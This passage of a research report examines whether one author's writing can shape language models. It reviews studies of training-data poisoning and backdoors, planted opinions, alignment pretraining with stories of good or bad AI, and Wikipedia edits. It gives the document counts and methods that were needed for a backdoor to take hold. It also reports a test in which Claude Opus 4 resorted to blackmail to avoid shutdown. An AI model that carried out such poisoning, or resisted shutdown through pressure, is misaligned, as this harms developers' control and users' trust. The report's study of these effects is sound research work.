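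Sharing the credit fairly wouldn't necessarily make a single book look important. If 100,000 interchangeable books together raised a benchmark score by five points, each would have a Shapley value of 0.00005 points. Meta could be right that each book had a negligible effect, even if its model would score five points lower without all of them.

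## Whether results on data poisoning carry over to ordinary writing

Leaving one book out of a model's training data would barely change its benchmark scores, but security researchers have changed models' behaviour with a few hundred documents. They study data poisoning, which means placing text in a training corpus to cause behaviour the developer doesn't want. Their best-known results are only limited evidence that an author could shape a model, because they concern backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. An author wants to affect answers to ordinary questions.

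### What 250 documents did

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the ordinary text, meant to teach the models a backdoor that made them write gibberish when a rare trigger appeared in the prompt. The backdoor didn't take hold with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned it and still wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

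The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest models and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest, so the result changed little even though the share fell more than twentyfold. Models with 600 million and 2 billion weights also learned the backdoor about equally well when trained with half or twice the usual amount of ordinary text.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Although the planted examples' share of the text varied from 0.1% to 5%, success depended almost entirely on how many of them the model had read. The model needed more examples when many fell into the same batch. The researchers suspect that the number of separate updates to the weights matters too.

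These experiments stop at 260 billion tokens. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 58 times as large, and the same number of documents may not be enough at that size. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviours take more documents.

### Why the share hardly mattered

Poisoning probably still works despite extra training text because the trigger is rare, and nothing else in the corpus teaches the model a different response to it. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could make up for the extra text they read, but that can't explain the runs in which only the amount of text changed.

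Imagine a model that simply learns how often each continuation follows a given context. If the trigger occurs in 250 documents and gibberish follows it every time, the model learns to write gibberish 100% of the time, however much other text it reads. Now suppose that 250 pages support an opinion and 10,000 oppose it. The supporters have 2.4% of the pages on the question. In a corpus ten times as large, with 100,000 opposing pages, the same 250 have only 0.25%. In both cases, what counts is

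share of the relevant text = a ÷ (a + b),

where a is the amount of text on one side and b the amount on the other. For a rare trigger, b is zero and the size of the corpus drops out. For an opinion on a common subject, b grows with the corpus. Real models generalise as well as count, so this is only a rough guide.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) measured what happens when the two sides do compete. They continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, using only statements about 52 established facts, such as which animal runs fastest. The statements came in several styles, from news to forum posts, and some were false.

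| Share of statements that were false | Answers that followed the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55% |

A minority view therefore had little effect when most of the text on the same question contradicted it. However, answers about concrete, common facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones.

The running author may have written a tenth of everything on a narrow subject. If the other nine tenths contradict the author's main claim, these results suggest that the model will usually produce the majority's view. If the other pages never discuss that claim, they hardly compete with it, even though they cover the same subject.

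An author's writing might influence a model slightly more if it is correct. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes training small models on problems that each appeared twice, once with the correct answer and once with a random error. A model that only matched frequencies would prefer the correct answer half the time. The largest model, with 86 million weights, preferred it 59% of the time, while models with 3.5 to 26 million weights did no better than chance. The paper suggests that random errors are harder to learn because the model can't predict them from the problem, and that a consistent set of false beliefs would not have this disadvantage. Most opposing views on a disputed subject are consistent in this sense.

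On political subjects, some of the opposing text may also come from governments. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles and estimates that such outlets supply up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Russian and Ukrainian state media, for example, take opposite positions on Crimea, so an essayist with a thousand posts on the subject would be adding to an argument between much larger sources.

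### Opinions planted without a trigger

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of planted opinions in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was planted text. In one version, the planted text consisted of conversations in which an assistant always favoured one company over its rival, or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. There were 50 comparisons of each kind.

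The models then went through post-training on example answers and preference data, none of it planted. Afterwards, they still favored the planted side more often than models trained without the planted text, including on questions that weren't in their training data. The bias didn't depend on a trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked.

This took a lot of text, though. A share of 0.1% came to 100 million tokens, or about a million for each comparison if Zhang and colleagues divided them evenly. That much text on a single question, such as whether Citroën is better than Renault, would be more than three quarters of everything the running author has written. A gibberish backdoor survived post-training at a share of 0.001%, but the researchers didn't test opinions below 0.1%.

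*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues that used a smaller amount of poisoned text, with medical misinformation making up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. Accurate medical writing in the training data evidently doesn't cancel every effect of a small share of misinformation.

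Graf and colleagues, whose estimates of comment survival appeared earlier, also tested whether planted opinions affect a model when they make up different shares of the training data. For each of three pairs of companies, they wrote 60 short questions and answers that always favoured the same company, using 40 for training and 20 for testing. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text from Dolma 3, then on example conversations that contained no planted text. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

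When the planted text made up 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model scored 63.7%, which was 11.2 points higher than a model trained without it (52.5%). After instruction tuning (further training on example conversations), the difference was only 2.3 points. That could be noise, since there were just 20 test items for each pair of companies. But in this format the difference after tuning was positive for all 15 combinations of model size and share of planted text, so a small real effect is likely.

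The planted text in those runs was formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Graf and colleagues also tried a version without labels, in which an ordinary question is followed by its answer, which is closer to what an essayist might write. At a share of 0.1%, this version raised the largest model's score by 18.2 points before instruction tuning. After tuning, the model scored 0.3 points below the one without planted text, so no measurable effect remained.

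### Count or share for an opinion

If teaching a model an opinion takes 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, it takes 150 million tokens, or 115 times the lifetime output of the author in the running example. If it takes a fixed amount of text instead, the 520,000 tokens used to poison the largest model might be enough, and the author could write that much in a little over a year at a thousand words a day.

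Graf and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per weight, so the number of planted tokens is

40 × number of weights × planted share.

The table applies this to some of their runs with the conversation format, in order of the amount of planted text.

| Planted tokens | Model's weights | Planted share | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after it |
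|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 points | +1.8 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

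Before instruction tuning, the amount of planted text predicts the shift better than its share of the training data does. The models with 65 million and 709 million weights shifted by similar amounts after training on under 300,000 planted tokens each, although the share was ten times as high for the smaller model. Among models with the same share, 0.001%, the shift ranged from 3.0 to 11.2 points.

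This calculation uses data from an experiment designed for another purpose, and model size confounds it. The models that read more ordinary text were also larger, and larger models learn more from each example. Dilution might have weakened the effect while size strengthened it. There is a hint of this in the runs with 520,000 and 600,000 planted tokens, where the smaller model, which had the higher share of planted text, shifted by nearly 5 points more. To separate the two, a researcher would have to change only the amount of ordinary text, keeping the model and the planted text the same. Graf and colleagues, who studied opinions, didn't do this, though Souly and colleagues did it for a backdoor.

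The planted text also had little competition, since without it the models scored between 52% and 55%, close to no preference. A number of tokens that shifts a balanced comparison between two car makers may have no effect on a view that most of the corpus opposes.

The planted text was also very repetitive. At roughly 50 tokens each, the 40 items total about 2,000 tokens, so the largest model was trained on each item about 260 times at the lowest share and 26,000 times at the highest. Deduplication would remove nearly all of those copies from a real corpus. Even at the highest share, the model favoured the promoted company only 71.5% of the time. This repetition didn't produce a general preference, which fits the earlier evidence that models need varied wording.

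### A theory of how poisoning scales

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how much poisoned text damages a model's ability to predict ordinary text. In their training runs, the damage roughly followed a power law,

damage ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the poisoned share of the training text, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They prove that if the training loss changes smoothly with ε and the model has reached its best possible state, a should normally be 2. A share ten times smaller would then do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, so something in that picture must be wrong for real models.

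To find out what, they solve a much simpler linear model in which each example carries information about one of many features. Most examples are ordinary, but a few are extreme, and a number q describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer. The model limits the influence of extreme examples, which keeps out some of the poison but also discards useful information. The best compromise depends on how much data there is for each feature:

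| Amount of data | Exponent a | Value if q = 4 | Reduction in damage when the share falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of examples per feature | q ÷ (q + 2) | 0.67 | 4.6-fold |
| So many examples per feature that data are effectively unlimited | 2 − 2 ÷ q | 1.5 | 32-fold |

Small shares therefore do relatively more harm when data are scarce. This resembles the rare-trigger case, where the training data contain little or no ordinary text that could outweigh the planted examples. But the theory concerns average damage across all ordinary text, and Halder and colleagues didn't measure planted behaviours or beliefs. The theory doesn't conflict with the 250-document result, since a backdoor can work perfectly while the model's average predictions hardly change. An author can't use these exponents to estimate how persuasive an essay will be.

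### From a backdoor to a belief or a persona

The example author's blog supplies about 350,000 tokens at average weight, not far below the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Inferring from this that the blog could change a model's beliefs, or even its persona, depends on five premises. Four of them hold for the backdoor, and results are mixed on the other, that the effect survives post-training.

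| Premise | For a belief | For the default persona |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity: few other pages deal with the same thing | Holds for a new term or an obscure subject | Fails |
| Competition: those pages don't favour a different result | Depends on the claim | Fails |
| Repetition: the author makes the same point often enough | Possible, but takes most of the author's output | Holds for the author's manner |
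| Survival: the effect outlasts post-training | Plausible where developers have no reason to intervene | Doubtful |
| Measurability: a test can separate the effect from other causes | Possible with a comparison model | Very difficult |

The backdoor needs so few documents because its trigger is rare. An author who coins a term or reports an unrecorded event is in a similar position, because the author's pages may be the only ones that mention it. This isn't true of an author who argues for atheism, which many other pages discuss. A model's persona isn't tied to a rare trigger either, since it shows in every conversation, and any page on which somebody explains, advises or argues could affect how the model does those things.

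An author's writing competes with what other pages say. Even on a popular subject, an unusual claim may not be directly contradicted. If many pages do contradict it, the result depends on the author's share of the text on that question, which shrinks as the corpus grows. An author who wants to shape the model's persona competes with the manner and values of everyone else in the corpus, and then with the character the developer has chosen.

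An author would find it harder to repeat a belief often enough than the similar token counts suggest. After losses in collection and filtering, a model that gave the author's posts average weight would train on about 26% of them, so the author would have to write some 950 posts about one point for the model to train on 250. Even that may be too few, since it usually took thousands of synthetic documents to implant a false claim.

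An author's manner and values, by contrast, can appear in every post without special effort. But a model can learn to predict an author's manner without adopting it, just as it can recognise an author without using their terms.

The evidence conflicts most on whether planted behaviours survive post-training. Souly and colleagues nearly removed the language-switching backdoor from their Pythia model by training it briefly to answer German questions in English. That training targeted the planted behaviour directly, and they didn't test a realistic post-training process. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, planted opinions survived, but a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests didn't measurably survive safety training. Graf and colleagues found that planted opinions faded more in larger models after instruction tuning.

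Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted an association between a cue and an action in models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. The association survived training on example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning, and it was stronger in the larger models. In most configurations, ordinary prose that described the association planted it more effectively than sample conversations that demonstrated it.

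The two studies used models of overlapping sizes, so size alone can't explain the difference. Hu and colleagues used documents on thousands of topics in dozens of styles, whereas Graf and colleagues repeated 40 items. Post-training may also have preserved Hu and colleagues' association because nothing in it taught the models that the association was wrong. Training on conversations could more easily change how a model answers a question about two companies.

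If that is right, an author's writing is most likely to influence a model's beliefs on subjects that developers have no reason to train it on, and least likely to influence its persona, which developers shape deliberately. Experiments that add text about AI to a model's training data test this more directly.

Measuring a backdoor is simple. A researcher gives the same model the same prompts with and without the trigger, and the difference between normal prose and gibberish is unmistakable. A belief has no trigger to remove, so the comparison has to be with a model trained without the author's text. The effect may also be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.3-point shift at the 5% significance level, a researcher would need to ask each model about

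2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.023² ≈ 7,400

independent questions. An 11.2-point shift would take only about 310. These figures don't include the random differences between training runs.

The choice of score matters too. Zhang and colleagues and Graf and colleagues both compared the probabilities of two fixed answers, but a chatbot might rarely give either of them. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* describes another problem with such comparisons. Suppose half of the text on a question supports the author in one repeated sentence, and the other half opposes the author in ten equally common sentences. A model that matched these frequencies would give the author's sentence a probability of 50% and each opposing sentence 5%. The author's sentence would score higher in every comparison between two sentences, even though the text was evenly divided.

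A researcher testing for a persona would first have to decide which of the author's traits to look for. Many people share traits such as patience or dry humour, so finding one in a model wouldn't show that it came from this author without a comparison model.

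## Attempts to shape a model's values through public text

If most writing about AI describes machines that deceive their makers or refuse to shut down, a model trained on it and told that it is an AI may behave the same way. In 2025, the researcher Alex Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what an AI's developers intend. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by changing the text about AI that models were trained on before post-training.

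### Models that read about good and bad AI

The researchers trained each model, which had 6.9 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They left the data unchanged for one model and removed nearly all text about AI for another. For the rest, they added synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and makes either a good choice or a bad one. The documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative. In the models that received them throughout training, these documents made up about 1% of the tokens, or 5.5 billion.

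Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 test questions for the models, based on texts about AI safety. Each question offered one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions that had matching synthetic documents. For the last column, the models had been through post-training and received a system prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

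| Change to the training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout training | 9% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Well-behaved AI, last billion tokens only | 1% | 9% |
| Badly behaved AI, throughout training | 51% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AI, midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
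| Badly behaved AI, last billion tokens only | 74% | 43% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even on the other 1,503 questions, for which the researchers had generated no documents. On those, misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6% before post-training.

The often-quoted rise from 45% to 51% is much less informative. The researchers asked each question with its two answers in both orders, so a model that answered at random or always picked the first option would score 50%. The unaltered model had the strongest preference for one position, so some of its 45% probably reflects the order of the answers rather than their content. On the questions with no matching documents, the model that scored 51% chose the misaligned action 40% of the time, about as often as the unaltered model. The models given documents about badly behaved AI only late in training changed much more, reaching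 60% and 68% on those questions.

Removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points before post-training and by 6 points afterwards. The filter discarded 9.3% of the web text, including pages on biology and military affairs that only mentioned a robot and something dangerous, so the missing stories about AI may not explain the whole change. The discarded text came to 46.5 billion tokens, about 36,000 times the lifetime output of the author in the running example. That difference in scale offers some reassurance to writers who worry that their own warnings about AI will make models dangerous.

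### Why the late documents did more

Some models were trained on synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens after it. These models received about 500 million tokens of the documents, an eleventh of what the other models received, but before post-training their answers had changed more. This fits the earlier evidence on text used late in training. In the extra billion tokens, synthetic documents also made up half of the data, a concentration closer to fine-tuning than to ordinary pretraining.

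The advantage mostly disappeared during post-training. Among the models trained on documents about well-behaved AI, those given the documents throughout training or at the very end finished at 9%, while the one given them in midtraining finished at 14%. Tice and colleagues also found that the models' answers had usually stopped changing early in midtraining, so fewer than 500 million tokens might be enough.

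The results for models trained on documents about badly behaved AI are harder to explain. After post-training, the model trained on such documents throughout made misaligned choices 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the unaltered model. Models trained on them late made more such choices than the unaltered model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in post-training. But they trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000, and their error bars of around two points cover differences in prompt wording, not differences between training runs. Repeating the training runs would show whether the result is real.

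### How far the change reached

Questions with matching documents had an average of about 2,800 of them on each side. At roughly 740 tokens per document, that is 2 million tokens per question, more than the example author's lifetime output. The models had therefore read thousands of descriptions of an AI in a similar situation making the choice that the test counted as correct. The results on the 1,503 questions without matching documents rule out simple memorisation of answers, but those questions involved the same sort of dilemma in the same format.

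Other tests showed smaller effects. The models hardly differed on a questionnaire about broad personality traits such as openness and agreeableness. They differed somewhat in darker traits such as psychopathy, but post-training removed most of those differences. Under the standard set out at the start of this report, a persona has changed only if the change shows in ordinary conversations on unrelated subjects. These results look more like a changed expectation about what an AI does in a crisis.

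That expectation persisted through further training on 728 million tokens of code and multiple-choice questions, which left the models' rates of misaligned choices roughly unchanged. However, it gave no protection against harmful training. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all of them, including the one trained on text about well-behaved AI, began to give misaligned answers on other subjects too.

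Two-option questions also can't show what a model would do over a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this and say that models of this size aren't capable enough for such a test.

### Five thousand novels

In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Aaron Silverbook proposed putting such stories on the public web, rather than adding them directly to a training set as researchers can. He guessed that training data contained about a billion words of fiction about AI and that the AI misbehaved in 70% of it, leaving 300 million words about good AI. A language model could write a 100,000-word novel for a few dollars, so matching those 300 million words would take 3,000 novels and cost about $7,000.

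Scott Alexander had already suggested the same thing as a joke at the end of a sceptical post about self-fulfilling misalignment. He then gave Silverbook a $5,000 grant to try it, according to the announcement quoted in *Here's an Idea for You* (2025).

Silverbook describes the results in *Silicon Morality Plays*. Models are bad at ending a story, so he gave them the plots of existing works, many out of copyright, and had them add a helpful AI companion. In one, Huckleberry Finn has an AI friend who never turns evil. Silverbook produced 5,000 novels this way, then a second collection of 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each. These stories left out AI. Their heroes were a kind of angel, identified by an invented symbol, who were always good to humans. The plan was to train a model on the stories and then tell it, in the system prompt, that it was one of these beings.

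Tice and colleagues tested both kinds of fiction in midtraining. One dataset had 5,219 novels totaling 881 million tokens, and its description matches Silverbook's first collection. The other had 28,872 stories about the invented beings. Both did much worse than the documents about AI facing high-stakes decisions. The stories reduced misaligned choices compared with the unaltered model, but only when the prompt identified the model as one of the beings. They may explain only part of that reduction, because the researchers had also removed ordinary text about AI from this model's training data, which reduces misaligned choices by itself.

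The comparison put the novels at a disadvantage because the test asked about the situations that the other documents described. A scene with a friendly companion on a raft, for example, has little to do with designing a successor. Most of the text in a novel is also about scenery, plot and other characters. Silverbook drew a similar lesson in *Special Persona Training*. He calls the result mildly positive but says he has become more pessimistic about fiction. Dense, repetitive statements that the beings are good, and that the model is one of them, seemed to work better.

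Anthropic has had more success with fiction. Its *Teaching Claude why* reports that alignment improved after training on stories about AIs behaving admirably, and on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's written account of the values it wants Claude to have. Neither looked anything like the tests. Training on prompts very similar to a test for blackmail reduced blackmail, but didn't improve Claude's results on a separate assessment. Claude is presumably far more capable than a model with 6.9 billion weights, which may make it better at applying the moral of a story to a new situation.

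In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) gives their explanation as the most likely one, with science fiction as the source. The success of the new stories doesn't confirm this, because they might suppress blackmail equally well if the model had learned it from thrillers about human blackmailers. To test the explanation, researchers would have to remove the science fiction and train again.

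None of these experiments tested Silverbook's original plan, because the researchers put the stories into the training data themselves. If he had relied on crawlers, the novels would have had to get through collection and filtering, and a developer who noticed 5,000 machine-written books from one source could easily leave them out.

### What 125 Wikipedia edits did

Brazilek and colleagues studied the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced passages about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on restaurants, supermarkets, politicians and other subjects. Their main claim is that the group's 125 edits to 115 pages measurably shape how language models handle animal welfare. One of the three authors belongs to the group, and all three disclose affiliations with animal welfare organisations.

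In the first of three experiments, the researchers paired 36 edited sections with 36 other sections of the same articles, such as a company's history. They used TrackStar, the influence method described earlier, to rank all 72 by their connection to answers from Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights. Edited sections took 68% of the top five places for 80 questions about animal welfare. For 90 questions about other matters, such as how many stores a supermarket has, they took 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

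The ranking shows that passages about animal welfare are more relevant to questions about animal welfare than passages about store locations are, which an ordinary word search would probably also find. It included only these 72 sections, so the edits never competed with the rest of Llama's training data. TrackStar can also score a text that wasn't in the model's training data, because it needs only the finished weights and the text. The researchers don't give the dates of the edits, which could show whether any were online before Llama's training data cutoff.

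The second experiment used MAGIC, which calculates a document's counterfactual effect. Running it on a full pretraining corpus would have been impractical, so the researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 236 documents. Half were the edits and half were random passages from other Wikipedia articles. They repeated this with the documents in five different orders. Each time, the ten documents with the most influence on the animal welfare questions were all edits, compared with four to six of the top ten for the other questions.

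This study also compares text on the subject with text on unrelated subjects. Other text about animal welfare, such as a charity's leaflet or an egg producer's press release, might have had as much effect as the volunteers' edits. Brazilek and colleagues say future work should use animal welfare text by other people as a control, to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the volunteers' framing.

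The third experiment compared a model fine-tuned on the edits with one fine-tuned on the random passages, using perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each token. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing between ten equally likely tokens. On the animal welfare text, the model without fine-tuning scored 11.9, the model trained on the edits 8.4, and the model trained on the random passages 12.4. The paper's abstract describes this text as held-out, meaning neither model was trained on it, but the methods section describes testing the models on the same two sets of text used to train them. If that is right, the improvement shows only that a model gets better at predicting text it was trained on.

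The researchers argue that the effect would shrink only two- to fivefold in a frontier model. One of their calculations assumes that the small model's corpus had a trillion tokens and the frontier model's has 15 trillion, and that the larger one gives Wikipedia nine times the usual weight:

15 trillion ÷ (9 × 1 trillion) ≈ 1.7.

But they measured the effect in a set of 236 documents, not in a corpus of a trillion tokens. Suppose the 118 edited passages average 300 tokens, or about 35,000 in all. Even if the model read each of them nine times, they would make up

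9 × 35,000 ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 21 parts in a billion

of the corpus. In the fine-tuning set they made up about half, a share more than 20 million times as large. The effect needn't shrink by the same factor, since an edit about an obscure subject competes with little other text. Still, the true dilution could be far greater than fivefold. The assumed weighting is doubtful too, since Olmo 3's pretraining made less than one pass over Wikipedia.

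The researchers also point out that the same facts appear in news stories, trade publications and press releases. They argue that these other pages would reinforce the edits and so help the effect persist. However, the overlap also suggests a smaller counterfactual effect, because a model trained on 50 news stories about a broken promise on cage-free eggs may learn about it without Wikipedia.

Writers may still find it useful to know that edits describing particular commitments, with dates and named organisations, ranked near the top most often. Scorecard ratings and brief statements of a politician's position seldom ranked that high.

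A better test would be fairly easy to run. The volunteers could list 200 articles they are able to improve, choose 100 at random, and edit only those. After a company releases a model trained on later data, the volunteers could ask it about all 200 subjects with web search off. Graders who don't know which articles were edited would then count the answers that mention animal welfare. Because the choice was random, any difference beyond chance would be an effect of the edits, including any effect through other websites that copied them. If the model mentioned animal welfare for 20% of the unedited subjects, the figure for the edited ones would have to be about 38% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

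The volunteers would have to stay within Wikipedia's rules. Commenters on *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia* object that the encyclopaedia is supposed to be neutral and that it bans recruiting people to influence its editors' decisions. A defender of the group replies that its members use reliable sources and neutral language.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin articles in many languages, works on a much larger scale and doesn't depend on the approval of other editors. Its claims could reach a chatbot's users through retrieval or training, and each route would need separate evidence.

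If a chatbot repeats a false claim and links to one of the network's articles, the link is good evidence that the chatbot retrieved the claim, as with the BBC reporter's hot dog ranking. Without a link, the chatbot could have retrieved the claim or learned it in training, and in either case the source could be another site, since the network republishes other people's work.

If a model still repeated the claim with web search off, it would have learned it from its training data, though not necessarily from these sites. Deduplication should remove many of the network's verbatim copies, but it would not remove translations. The most convincing evidence would be a false claim that appeared only on the network and that a newer model repeats without search but an older one does not.

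### Does post-training override the corpus?

Alexander's objection, in Astral Codex Ten, is that companies will settle sensitive questions in post-training, whatever the corpus contains. The experiment on AI documents gives a direct measure of how much survives. Before post-training, the model that had read about well-behaved AI throughout made 36 percentage points fewer misaligned choices than the unaltered model. Afterwards the gap was 25 points, so

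25 ÷ 36 ≈ 69%

of it remained. For the model that read the documents only in the last billion tokens, the gap fell from 44 points to 25, and 57% remained. In its simplest form, then, the objection is wrong, because post-training doesn't always erase what a model learned before it.

But this post-training was weaker than the kind Alexander has in mind. Most of its safety examples were about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, whereas the test was about deception and the pursuit of power. It also left out reinforcement learning and training on a written constitution, both of which big AI companies use. Alexander expects post-training to target religion directly. The closest evidence on targeting an implanted behaviour this way is the German-switching backdoor, which such training nearly removed.

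Alexander says that post-training can change opinions it doesn't address, and gives the example that training models to be helpful pulls them towards Buddhism. The model given text about badly behaved AI throughout training may be another example. It made more misaligned choices than the unaltered model before post-training and fewer afterwards. If that result holds up, an author can't assume that any remaining influence will be in the intended direction.

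His objection holds up best on quantity. He predicts that a few people will try publishing thousands of novels and that "everyone else will drown in irrelevance". The documents that changed the models' choices totaled at least 500 million tokens, about 385 times the example author's lifetime output, and were consistent with one another on every dilemma. Even the thousands of novels did poorly. No experiment has yet shown one person's ordinary writing changing a model's values.

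A developer can produce this much text far more easily than an author can. Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million documents with existing models and could choose where in training to place them. Anthropic had the same advantage with its documents about Claude's constitution. Those documents shaped Claude because the company decided to train on them.

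## When developers choose one author's text for training

The author in the running example supplies 9 parts in 100 million of the corpus because the developer also trains on the writing of millions of other people. If somebody takes a finished model and trains it further on that author's work alone, the author's share of the new training data is 100%. The text will almost certainly change the model, but it is unclear what it will change and how much of the change will be due to the author.

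### Fine-tuning on a novelist's complete works

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested how well a model can learn a literary style this way. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task with the same instructions, which consisted of 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and an outline of the passage.

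For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works:

1. They bought the author's e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o described what happens in each passage.
3. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the original passages. They left out the passage that the test would ask for.

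The 28 writers then acted as expert judges, though never of their own work, alongside 131 ordinary readers recruited online. Three experts and five ordinary readers compared each pair of passages without knowing that a machine had written one of them, and the majority in each group decided the winner. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that the experts preferred the human's writing in 82.7% of comparisons when the models had only a prompt. After fine-tuning, the experts preferred the model's writing in 62.2%.

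| Comparisons that the model won | Prompt only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, on quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Experts, on closeness to the author's style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Ordinary readers, on quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Ordinary readers, on closeness to the author's style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

The 2025 paper also gives an odds ratio of 8.16 for the experts' judgements of style, which is easy to misread as eight votes to one. It divides the odds that a judge picks the model's passage by the odds that a judge picks the human's. If the model wins a share p of the votes, the ratio is

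(p ÷ (1 − p))²,

and a share of 74% gives about 8.1.

The model competed with people imitating authors such as Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro, rather than with the authors themselves, because judges might have recognised the originals. Besides the difference in training, the first column averages three models and 50 authors, while the second covers one model and 30 authors. When Chakrabarty and colleagues compared results for the same author, fine-tuning improved the model's style score for 29 of the 30 authors and its quality score for 22. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may imitate authors better from a prompt alone.

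Fine-tuning worked less well for some authors. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it*, Dhillon says the model still struggled to match Tony Tulathimutte's style. He suggests this is because Tulathimutte has written fewer books, which gave the model less to learn from, and because his internet slang and sudden changes of tone are hard to copy. The number of books may matter less than the style, since Chakrabarty and colleagues found almost no relationship between the amount of an author's text and readers' preference for the model's passages.

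Even the smallest collections were fairly large, however. Training cost $25 per million tokens, generating 100,000 words cost another $3, and the total ranged from $25 to $276 per author. The cheapest model therefore trained on about

(25 − 3) ÷ 25 ≈ 0.9 million tokens.

The running author's 1.3 million tokens would be within this range, and training on them once would cost about $33. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a tenth as much text.

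### Style without beliefs

In these experiments, the prompt named the author and supplied the events, so the model only had to write them up in that author's style. The judges scored style and quality, which don't show whether a model trained on Sally Rooney's novels has moved towards her politics. It is also hard to learn an author's beliefs from novels, because many of their characters disagree with the author.

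Some of the gain in quality may have little to do with the particular author. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés explained part of the experts' dislike of the flagged passages, and training on almost any good novelist might remove those clichés.

The 30 fine-tuned models would make good controls for one another. A researcher could use the Atwood model to generate the Rooney passages and see how much of the improvement depends on training on the right author. To test whether a model also picks up its author's beliefs, the researcher could give every model the same questions about marriage or money, without naming an author, and check whether graders can match the answers to the authors' published opinions.

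### A constitution as training text

Anthropic shapes Claude, a model that the public uses, with a constitution whose lead authors are Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith. According to Anthropic's acknowledgements, which Currier (2026) reproduces on a copyright blog, Askell wrote most of the constitution and Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. Other contributors include Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky and several Claude models. The document is over 35,000 tokens long, according to Willison (2026) in *Claude's new constitution*, and that is less than 3% of what this report's example author has written.

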